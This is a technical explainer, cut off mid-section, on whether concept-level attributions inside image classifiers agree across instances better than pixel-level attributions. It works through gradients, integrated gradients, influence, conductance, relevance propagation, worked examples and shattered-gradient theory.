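# Consistency across instances of concept-level and input-level attributions in neural networks

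## What is being compared, and what consistency across instances means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each label it knows, such as "sports car" or "pelican". An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the network's input or inner workings mattered to that result. A classifier might label two photographs "sports car", one with the car's front wheel near the lower left corner and the other with the car facing the opposite way and the wheel on the right. For the first photograph, one attribution might give high scores to the pixels at lower left, and another might give a high score to a unit inside the network that responds to wheels. Both can be correct. But the lower left corner of the second photograph may show only road, so the high pixel scores seem unlikely to carry over to it, while the wheel unit's high score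 might.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) turned this intuition into a general claim in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. The claim needs testing because a network may not contain a wheel unit, and if it does, that unit may not matter to every car.

### Units, activations and gradients

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each place in a layer that produces a number is called a unit, or neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation for that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

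Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, in which a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, one per position. This grid is called a channel. To get one score per channel, researchers usually add up the scores across the grid, which keeps the fact that the filter found a wheel, for example, but loses the wheel's position.

A unit can be highly active without affecting the output. For example, it may respond strongly to the rider in a picture but contribute nothing to the classification "horse". Most attribution methods therefore start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel value or unit activation changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Standard software computes the gradients for all pixels and units in one backward pass through the network.

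An input-level attribution scores the entries of an instance $x$, such as pixels or words. Scoring internal units requires choosing where to cut the network $f$ into two parts, a choice Leino and colleagues call a slice. The lower part $h$ maps $x$ to activations $z = h(x)$, and the upper part $g$ maps $z$ to the output, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. An attribution to internal units scores the entries of $z$, and it becomes a concept-level attribution when someone interprets those units as standing for concepts such as "wheel" or "fur".

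### A unit is not automatically a concept

Working out which concept a channel encodes is a separate step from scoring the channel, and it can go wrong. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) score individual channels and point out that the scores alone are not enough to identify the concept. To identify it, they collect the images for which the channel mattered most and look at what these have in common.

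Other studies settle the question by convention. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) treats every channel as a separate concept because this gives the most fine-grained explanations. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does the same with the filters of a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

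The convention is convenient, but the evidence for it is patchy. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), 32 of the 64 neurons in one layer passed a test that required activation on at least 80 per cent of pictures of the proposed concept. One of them, labelled "field", was active on about 94 per cent of the pictures of fields, but also on 75 per cent of the other pictures. Labels also depend on the pictures used to find them. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), the same neuron is labelled "pool table" using one collection of annotated images and "airplane" using another. A neuron may also respond to several concepts, at different levels of activation, as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports for language models.

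Partly for these reasons, many researchers look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes directions as typically more coherent in meaning than single neurons. *FaCT* (2025) makes a related comparison, using a score for how consistent a concept is across images. Concepts extracted from a layer score 0.37, while the raw channels of a comparable network score 0.09.

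*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) fits a "wheel" direction inside an object detector. An ordinary pixel map highlighted features of the whole object, while the map for the wheel direction concentrated on the wheels. The wheel map did this convincingly only where the chosen layer encoded wheels as a direction and the detector used that encoding for that detection. "The wheel unit" is therefore a hypothesis about a particular layer of a particular network.

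### The attribution methods

**Gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the derivative of the class score at the image in hand:

$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x}$$

This is how fast the score would change if pixel $i$ alone changed a little. The saliency map shows the absolute value of this rate for each pixel, or the largest absolute value over the colour channels if the image is in colour. The justification is that any smooth function is approximately linear near a given input, and in a linear model a pixel's coefficient is its importance. The drawback is that the function's behaviour so close to the input may be uninformative.

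**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy needs a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the instance:

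$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is the change in pixel $i$ from its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient with respect to that pixel along the path. In the example, the pixel changes by 2 and the gradient is 1 for half of the path, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

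**Distributional influence.** Leino and colleagues move the derivative inside the network and average it over a set of instances:

$$\chi_j^s(f,P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

This is the average sensitivity of the output to unit $j$ over a chosen distribution of instances. The user makes three choices. The slice $s$ sets the layer. The quantity of interest $f$ is the output to be explained, such as the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". For that difference, the most influential unit usually marked the car's roof. The distribution of interest $P$ sets which instances the scores describe. If $P$ contains one instance, the formula returns the plain gradient at that instance; if it covers all images of cars, it returns a class average. The formula can also be derived from a list of axioms.

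The name "internal influence" now also has a narrower use. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses it for an average along the line from a baseline (zero unless the user supplies one) to a single instance. Captum does not average over a class, though the user can do so afterwards.

**Conductance.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, ask how much of the integrated-gradients attribution flows through a given unit $y$:

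$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right|_{p(\alpha)} \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|_{p(\alpha)} (x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$$

Here $p(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the instance. The extra factor $\partial y/\partial x_i$ accounts for how the unit's activation changes with the input. So conductance combines the change in the unit's activation with the effect of that change on the output, and the conductances of one layer again add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

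Their simplest example shows how far the two measures can differ. Let a unit compute $y = -x$ and let the output equal $y$. Going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 takes the output from 0 to −1. The influence of $y$ is +1 and its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues count the +1 as an error of sign. Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different things, sensitivity on one side and a share of the output on the other, and that only somebody who insists on completeness will see an error. They have a point: raising $y$ really would raise the output, and $y$ really did pull the output down. But a study that averages one of these quantities over a class is not averaging the other, even where both papers speak of important neurons. (Most later authors use "attribution" for either kind.)

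**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) divides a network's output score, called relevance, among the input pixels. The output unit starts with all the relevance. The method distributes each unit's relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For example, if three units contribute 3, 2 and −1 to an output of 4, they receive relevances of 3, 2 and −1, and the first unit's 3 is then split among its own inputs. The total stays the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues define the method by this conservation rule rather than by one formula, so several variants exist and their relevance scores differ.

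The method computes relevance at every layer, so one pass gives scores for both channels and pixels. Achtibat and colleagues add a filter, called concept relevance propagation, that passes relevance down through only one chosen channel. The resulting pixel map shows which parts of this image that channel used.

The experiments also use a few other methods. Gradient times activation multiplies a unit's derivative by its activation. Grad-CAM, as described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), averages each channel's gradients into one weight, takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and smooths the resulting maps. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of one instance.

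### The claim of 2018

Leino and colleagues state their claim where they introduce slices, and it contains three assertions.

1. Internal attributions carry over: "influence measurements on internal units lead to explanations that generalize across instances".
2. Pixel attributions usually do not.
3. The reason is that "learned concepts can manifest themselves in many different ways in the input space", so that the influence of any particular pixel varies a great deal from instance to instance.

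The paper's wording varies. Here the claim is that pixels "usually" fail, but in the introduction it is that explanations by input regions "do not generalize beyond a single test point", with no exceptions. The paper also later limits its claim about internal units to "a high internal layer".

Each assertion could be true without the others. Pixel attributions might agree fairly well across handwritten digits that fill the same small frame, because their strokes are in roughly the same places. Internal attributions could disagree if a network recognised cars from the side by their wheels and cars from the front by their grilles, because the class average would then describe neither group. The explanation could also be wrong even if both observations are correct. Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, and noise alone would make two pixel maps disagree even if the wheels were in the same place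 in both images. The paper's main evidence, a removal experiment on five classes of images, compares internal units with pixels but does not test why they differ.

### Three kinds of stability

"Stable", "robust" and "consistent" get used loosely in this literature, and three different properties hide behind them.

The 2018 claim concerns cross-instance consistency. Testing it means keeping the network and the attribution method fixed, changing the instance, usually to another member of the same class, and checking whether the scores agree. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, explains why some agreement is expected. A well-trained model shown many horses should rely on similar features each time, such as legs or tails, and a good attribution method should reveal this.

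Local robustness concerns a single instance and slightly altered copies of it. Tan quotes the usual condition, which for an attribution $A(x)$ and a small change $\epsilon$ reads

$$\lVert A(x) - A(x+\epsilon)\rVert \le L\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert$$

so that the scores may move by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the input. A pixel map can pass this test easily and still be no guide to the next car. The wheel stays where it is when somebody adds faint noise to the photograph.

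Refit stability means that an explanation still holds after the network is trained again, or after the concepts are extracted again from other data. Sundararajan and colleagues note that two different settings of the weights can give exactly the same function, and that training may end at either, depending on where it started. They want pixel attributions to be identical in that case. This requirement is harder even to state for internal units, because unit 76 of one trained network need not correspond to unit 76 of another. Unit scores might agree closely across all the cars in a collection and still be uninformative about the retrained network.

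### How to measure agreement between instances

The simplest measure is the spread of scores within a class. Dreyer and colleagues compute the standard deviation of each channel's score over the predictions of one class and call it explanation variation. A low value means that explanations vary little within the class. However, the value depends on the scale of the scores, and the measure assumes one typical pattern per class. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) allows several patterns per class. It sorts the vectors of channel scores into clusters, treats each cluster as a strategy of the model, and compares a new prediction with the nearest cluster centre. The side-view and front-view cars would each have their own cluster centre.

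One can also compare instances two at a time. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists the common similarity measures, including cosine similarity and the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two score vectors, while the rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Tan uses Spearman's and, for a different comparison, counts how many of the top 25 per cent of pixels two maps share; two random maps would share about a quarter of those pixels. If every score on one car is ten times the corresponding score on another, the spread is large but the rank correlation is perfect.

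High similarity proves little by itself, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Tan therefore also compares pairs from different classes and expects clearly less agreement there. Achtibat and colleagues found this problem in a bird classifier, where pixel maps almost always pointed to the head or upper body, whatever the bird. Comparing maps pixel by pixel also lowers the similarity score when a feature such as a wheel appears in a different place. Channel scores avoid this because they are summed over the channel's grid, which removes information about position. Some of the advantage of channels could therefore come from the summing rather than from what the network learned.

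Leino and colleagues use a more practical measure, how much is lost by applying a class-average ranking to a single instance. They rank the units by mean influence over the class, switch them off in that order on one image, and record how fast the output falls. They then repeat this with a ranking computed for that image alone. If the two curves are close, the class average was a good enough guide to the single image. The result depends mostly on whether the most important units are ranked correctly and very little on the order further down the list, so the test can show close agreement where a rank correlation over all 4,096 units of a layer would not.

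## Mathematical analysis: why an attribution changes from one instance to the next

In a purely linear network, gradient attributions are the same for every image, because the gradient of $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ is the list of coefficients $\alpha_i$. Real networks also contain nonlinear parts, whose gradients depend on the input. A ReLU can pass the signal from one image and block the signal from another, and a maximum passes on only its largest input, which can differ between images. How much an attribution varies depends on where these parts sit relative to the slice.

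### The chain rule

For a network cut into $f(x) = g(h(x))$, the chain rule gives the influence of pixel $i$ as

$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x} = \sum_j \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} \left.\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x}$$

The left factor in each term is the influence of internal unit $j$ for this instance. The right factor is an entry of the Jacobian of $h$, the table of rates at which each internal unit changes with each pixel. A pixel's influence can therefore change between instances because the gradient of $g$ changes, the Jacobian of $h$ changes, or both, while an internal unit's influence can change only because the gradient of $g$ does.

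Internal influence depends on the instance only through its activations $h(x)$, so two photographs with the same activations at the slice have the same internal influences, however different their pixels are. Leino and colleagues prove that averaging internal influence over a distribution of inputs gives the same result as averaging it over the activations those inputs produce. This makes their explanation of the 2018 claim precise. If $h$ gives the same activations for a wheel on the left and a wheel on the right, $g$ receives the same input for both photographs. The Jacobian still differs between them, and so do the pixel scores.

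However, one fewer source of variation does not guarantee less variation, because changes in the two factors can cancel in the sum. The argument also applies only to influence. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write both the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation as a product of matrices, one per layer, in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. A linear layer's matrix contains only weights for the gradient, but for relevance each entry is a share of a unit's sum, so it includes the activations. A wheel unit that supplies three quarters of a sum on one car and one quarter on another therefore receives different relevance, even if its influence is identical.

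### A worked example

The following function is an illustration with four pixels, not a trained network. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ light up for a wheel on the left, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for a wheel on the right:

$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1 + x_2,\; x_3 + x_4)$$

Each sum detects a wheel in one of the two places. The maximum represents "a wheel somewhere", and the output is twice the maximum. Instance A is $(1,1,0,0)$ and instance B is $(0,0,1,1)$, and both give an output of 4.

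On A, the left sum is 2 and the right sum is 0, so the maximum equals the left sum. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by twice as much, while a small increase in $x_3$ has no effect. The pixel influences are therefore $(2,2,0,0)$ on A and, by the same reasoning, $(0,0,2,2)$ on B. The unit after the maximum has influence 2 on both instances. The two sums are also internal units, but their influences change as completely as those of the pixels, from $(2,0)$ on A to $(0,2)$ on B.

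A single number can summarise this. For an attribution vector $a(x)$, let the consistency ratio be the squared length of the mean attribution divided by the mean squared length:

$$C = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[a]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a\rVert^2\right]}$$

The denominator equals the numerator plus the total variance of the scores. So $C$ is 1 if every instance has the same attribution, and 0 if the attributions average to zero.

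| Where the scores apply | Instance A | Instance B | Mean | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| The two sums | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Unit after the maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4/4 = 1 |

Now let the wheel appear in $K$ places, equally often, with no pixels in common. The $K$ attribution vectors are then at right angles to one another. If each has length $c$, their mean has squared length $K c^2 / K^2 = c^2/K$, the mean squared length is $c^2$, and

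$$C = \frac{1}{K}$$

If the wheel can appear in ten places, the pixel ratio is 0.1, while the ratio for the unit after the maximum stays at 1. The pixel ratio is higher when the places overlap, as the strokes of handwritten digits do, because for vectors of equal length $C$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of instances, including each instance paired with itself.

So the example supports the 2018 claim for a slice above the maximum, but not for the slice one step below it. The claim needs its limitation to "a high internal layer".

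The example also illustrates the earlier concern about summing. The two sums apply one filter at two positions, as a convolutional channel does. Adding the channel's influences over its positions gives 2 on both instances, and so a ratio of 1, even without the maximum. But adding the four pixel influences gives 4 on both instances, which is also a ratio of 1, so summing alone can produce the agreement between the instances.

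### The last hidden layer

In most classifiers, each class score is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, $f_c = \sum_j w_{cj} z_j + b_c$. The influence of unit $j$ on the score is

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_j} = w_{cj}$$

This is a fixed weight, the same for every input, so its variance is zero and $C = 1$ by construction. The influence on the difference between two class scores is also fixed, at $w_{cj} - w_{dj}$. The same is true of an untrained network, so perfect agreement at this layer is no evidence that its units represent concepts. The removal experiment of Leino and colleagues differs slightly from this case, because their network, VGG16, has another hidden layer between the units they removed and the class scores.

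Attributions that include the activation do vary at this layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that if the output is linear in the hidden units, a unit's conductance is its weight multiplied by its change in activation from the baseline. Suppose the wheel unit has a weight of 0.5 and a baseline activation of zero. Its conductance is 3 for a car that activates it at 6, and zero for a car whose wheels are hidden in long grass, which leaves the unit at its baseline. Its influence is 0.5 for both cars. This variation in conductance is appropriate, because the hidden wheels contributed nothing to the output.

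The same structure appears in lower layers, as Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, show for concepts that consist of several directions. They write the relevance of concept $k$ as

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Here $a$ holds the layer's activations, and the matrix $U_k$ selects the directions that represent the concept. The context vector $c$ holds the network's response to small changes in those activations and must be computed separately for each instance. The formula applies to layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Relevance can change because the concept is more or less present in the image, or because the layers above respond to it differently. If the class score is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations,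 relevance at that layer can change only because the concept is more or less present.

A choice of output can also bring variation back. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities $p_c$ that sum to 1. The influence of a last-layer unit on a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = p_c\left(w_{cj} - \sum_k p_k w_{kj}\right)$$

With two classes this reduces to $p(1-p)(w_{1j} - w_{2j})$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.0099 when it gives one class 0.99. One instance of each kind gives $C = 0.54$, although the units are in the same order on both and a rank correlation would be perfect. With more classes the order itself can change, because the sum in the brackets depends on which other classes receive some of the probability. Leino and colleagues use the softmax output in their example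 of the sports car's wheel, while Dhamdhere and colleagues compute conductance for the score before the softmax, so their spreads would not be comparable even if they used the same measure.

### A case in which the input is steadier

Nothing in the chain rule prevents the opposite of the 2018 claim. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

At $x = 2$, the first hidden unit is 2 and the second is 0, and the first accounts for the whole output. At $x = -2$, the first hidden unit is 0 and the second accounts for the whole output. The first unit's share therefore falls from 100 to 0 per cent while the second's rises from 0 to 100, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The input's share is 100 per cent in both cases.

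The reversal also occurs for influence if the slice comes just before the two ReLUs, so it is not just a result of a lone input always having a share of 100 per cent. The internal values there are $x$ and $-x$. Their influences are $(1, 0)$ at $x = 2$ and $(0, -1)$ at $x = -2$, so their ratio is again 0.5. The influence of the input is 1 at both points, because the fixed Jacobian $(1, -1)$ in the chain rule combines the two different internal gradients into the same total.

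*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) uses the same identity to set the starting weights of whole deep networks. Each layer has both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with mirrored weights $W$ and $-W$, so its output is $Wx$. The network is then linear and has the same input gradient for every image, even though its hidden units still switch on and off. It loses this property as soon as training changes the two blocks of weights so that they are no longer mirrored. How often trained networks come close to this case has to be measured.

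### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues mainly study how quickly gradients at different inputs become unrelated as a network gets deeper. They begin with a randomly weighted network that maps one number to another and has 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They compute its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changes like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs are almost unrelated.

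Their first theorem covers a fully connected ReLU network with $N$ units per layer, random weights of variance $2/N$, and a unit $L$ layers below the output. It assumes "typical" inputs: each input activates half of the units in every layer, and any two inputs activate a quarter of them in common. The correlation between the unit's gradients at two such inputs is then

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

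The proof works by counting paths from the unit up to the output. The gradient is a sum over these paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. Products along different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs equals the number of paths active for both inputs divided by the number active for one. Half of the units that one input activates in a layer are also active for the other input, so each layer halves this fraction. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

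Skip connections slow the decay by adding a layer's input to its output, which lets signals bypass the layer. In a residual network, which is built from these connections, the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 after ten layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, has a larger effect. If the network also multiplies each layer's own contribution by a factor $\beta$, the correlation falls only as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. Without skip connections, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers given small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

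$L$ counts the layers between a unit and the output, so the formula can be used to compare pixels with internal units. In a plain network with 16 layers, it gives a correlation of 1/4 for a unit two layers below the output and 1/65,536 for the pixels. When $L$ is zero, the correlation is 1, which agrees with the fixed weights at the last hidden layer. Internal influence near the output would therefore be more consistent than pixel influence even in a network with random weights, where no unit has learned anything about wheels. A fair test of the explanation by concepts should compare the trained network with an untrained copy of the same design.

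It is unclear how far the theorem applies to trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but do not calculate by how much. Two pictures of the same class may also share more active units than "typical" inputs do, especially in the upper layers, which would raise the correlation.

Smoothing can help distinguish this kind of noise from a change in the wheel's position. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, so its gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the border. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image removes much of the white noise, provided the copies land in different regions. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) explains that very small amounts of noise do not help because the copies stay in the same region. In the four-pixel example,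 the influences stay at $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2,2)$ under faint noise, and no amount of such averaging will make them agree. If smoothing makes two cars' pixel maps agree, the disagreement was mostly noise; if they still disagree, the position of the wheel becomes the more likely reason.

### Transformers

Later networks are often transformers, in which each word or image patch takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The network computes the weights from the input, which adds another way for gradients to vary. Close to any given input, a classical convolutional network is a linear function plus a constant. *LibraGrad* (2024) traces poor gradient attributions in vision transformers to several components that lack this property.

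Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate the two effects. Apart from a constant, they write a layer as $F(X) = L(X)X$, where $L(X)$ is the linear operation that the layer applies to this particular input. The product rule gives

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The term $L(X)$ is the operation the layer applies to the input. The other term describes how that operation would change if the input changed. For a ReLU, this term is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the input leaves the same units switched on. For attention, it is generally nonzero and can be much larger than $L(X)$.

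In one dimension, for example, $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 1 per cent of 1. Yet near $x = 2$, the gradient of $L(x)x$ swings between about −1 and 3, and inputs only 0.03 apart can have gradients at the two extremes. Wróbel and colleagues drop the unstable term and average what remains over slightly shifted and noisy copies of the image. They support the claim that this term amplifies instability with a similar constructed example and side-by-side heatmaps, so how much of the variation between instances it causes is still an open question.

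*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise from shattered gradients is pronounced in vision transformers but not visible in large language models. The paper mentions this only in passing, to justify a choice of method, but the observation suggests that something other than shattered gradients explains why a language model's token scores disagree between two prompts.

The theory of transformers at random initialisation has mostly dealt with the similarity between tokens of one sequence. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) explicitly studies this instead of the similarity between two data points. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates how the overlap between tokens changes from layer to layer, and derives the minimum skip-connection strength needed to train a network of a given depth. Token similarity is not the correlation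 between gradients at two different prompts, so neither paper gives a transformer version of the $1/2^L$ result.

### The axioms and what they leave open

Leino and colleagues justify their measure by a list of axioms, and one might hope that these guarantee some agreement between instances. Three of the axioms concern influence on inputs:

1. Linear agreement: for a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, the influence of input $i$ is $\alpha_i$.
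2. Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to input $i$ with probability 1 under the distribution $P$, then input $i$ has the same influence in both.
3. Distribution linearity: if $P$ is a mixture of several distributions, the influence under $P$ is the same mixture of the influences under each.

Their first theorem is that the average partial derivative is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms. This is the distributional influence formula with the slice placed at the input itself. For a distribution concentrated on a single instance, the proof replaces $f$ with a linear function that has the same partial derivative there. Linear agreement gives the influence for the linear function, and marginality implies that $f$ has the same influence. Any other distribution is a mixture of single instances, so distribution linearity yields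 the average.

Two more axioms extend the result to internal units. Slice invariance requires that the influence of unit $j$ stay the same however one cuts the rest of the network, as long as the unit's own value and its effect on the output are unchanged. Preprocessing requires that if a unit exactly reproduces one of the inputs from the others, it have the same influence that the input would have had. By the second theorem, only the distributional influence formula from 2018 meets these requirements.

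Marginality makes influence depend only on how the network behaves on instances that $P$ covers. Leino and colleagues justify this by arguing that behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Integrated gradients and conductance also use the points between the baseline and the instance, such as darkened photographs, which may not resemble anything in the class. Some of the variation in their attributions between cars could come from those points.

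The axioms determine the average but do not limit the spread around it. All three rows of the table above satisfy them, with ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For example, suppose $f(x) = c\lvert x\rvert$ and $x$ is 1 or −1 equally often. The influence is then $c$ on half the instances and $-c$ on the other half. The average is 0 for any $c$, while the variance is $c^2$ and can be arbitrarily large. Ranking features by the size of their class average would put this feature last, even though every output depends on it.

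Collecting more instances does not help with this, though it does make the estimate of the average more precise. Binder and colleagues calculate how fast averaged attributions converge. They consider altered copies of one image, but their inequality needs only independent draws, so it also covers random members of a class. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ instances, both for gradients and for layer-wise relevance propagation. The constant in front grows with the size of the network's weights for gradients, but not for LRP-β, the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

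If that variant uses only positive contributions, and the relevance at the output is 1, every score lies between 0 and 1. About 740 instances are enough to estimate a unit's average to within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. If negative contributions are included, the bound grows exponentially with depth and is of little practical use. But even a perfect estimate of the average can be far from the relevance on individual instances. If a unit has a relevance of 1 on half the cars and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, which differs from its relevance by 0.5 on every car.

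## Inspection of internal units: one concept in many input forms

Researchers inspect trained networks to find out whether they contain units that respond to a wheel wherever it appears. They look for the images that activate a unit, and then for the part of each image that causes the activation.

### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest method is to run many pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If they all show wheels, "wheel" is a reasonable label. The method needs no special tools, but it covers only the unit's highest activations.

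Another method is to synthesise a picture. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel's colour affects the unit's activation $a_j$, changes the colours to raise it, and repeats. The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_j(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R$ is a penalty for pictures that do not look natural. Without the penalty, the result is usually unrecognisable. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, recount, earlier researchers found that different random starting pictures usually led to the same final picture. One synthesised picture can therefore hide the fact that a unit responds to several kinds of input, or it can mix fragments of them.

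Both methods choose pictures by activation. Achtibat and colleagues choose them by relevance instead, which can change the label. In a VGG16 network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, they examined several channels that mattered for a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. The most activating pictures suggested that these channels detect white strokes. The most relevant pictures showed that the network mostly used the channels for white strokes in written characters.

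Relevance also depends on the output, so one channel can have a separate set of example pictures for each class. This makes it possible to compare what the same channel contributes to "safe" and to "puma".

### Concept relevance propagation, step by step

Example pictures suggest what a channel detects, but they do not show where it found it in a particular photograph. Concept relevance propagation adds the location. It works as follows:

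1. Run the photograph through the network and store every activation.
2. Choose the output to explain, such as "dog". Give this output its score as relevance, and give all other outputs zero.
3. Pass the relevance down by the usual rule of layer-wise relevance propagation until it reaches the layer that contains the channel of interest.
4. Keep the relevance of that channel at all its positions, and set the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero.
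5. Pass what is left down to the pixels by the usual rule.

In symbols, the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$ below it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$'s sum $z_j$. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user selects nothing, the mask is 1 everywhere and the ordinary rule applies.

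Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and a layer's "fur" channel receives 5 of it, its "eye" channel 2 and the remaining channels 3. Selecting "fur" gives a pixel map that adds up to 5 and lies on the fur. Adding the maps for every channel in the layer gives the ordinary pixel map, because the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ do not depend on which channels are selected. Each channel's map lies wherever its feature is in the image, so two dogs in different poses can have the same channel totals and quite different pixel maps, as Leino and colleagues described in 2018.

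The mask can also select channels in several layers, which shows how one feature depends on simpler ones. Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they labelled "animal on branch" in a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. Its relevance went mainly to channels in lower layers for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. They note that different routes through the network could activate the same channel. A picture with fur in place of feathers might also activate it.

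People still have to look at the pictures and name what they see. Achtibat and colleagues tested an easier version of this task, in which participants knew in advance to look for a black border around the picture and only had to judge whether it had affected a classifier's prediction. The researchers trained one classifier to depend on the border and another to ignore it, and tested 25 participants per explanation method. With concept maps and example pictures, participants recognised a real effect 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled one out 73 per cent of the time. The figures were 75 and 53 per cent with Grad-CAM, and 54 and 50 per cent with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants who saw integrated gradients were nevertheless the most confident.

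### Maps for directions

A similar map can be made for a concept that corresponds to a direction in a layer rather than to one channel. This direction is usually a concept activation vector, which is fitted to example pictures of a concept the user has chosen. TCAV, an earlier method, uses these vectors to test whether a class score tends to rise along the concept's direction. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects the intended concept without knowing where in the image the response lies. For the class "golf ball", a high score for the concept "dimples" is more convincing if the response lies on the ball and not on the grass.

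Their method subtracts the average activations for random pictures from the average for pictures of the concept. It then averages the result over positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ per channel. If $F_i$ is the grid of activations of channel $i$, the map for a new picture is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

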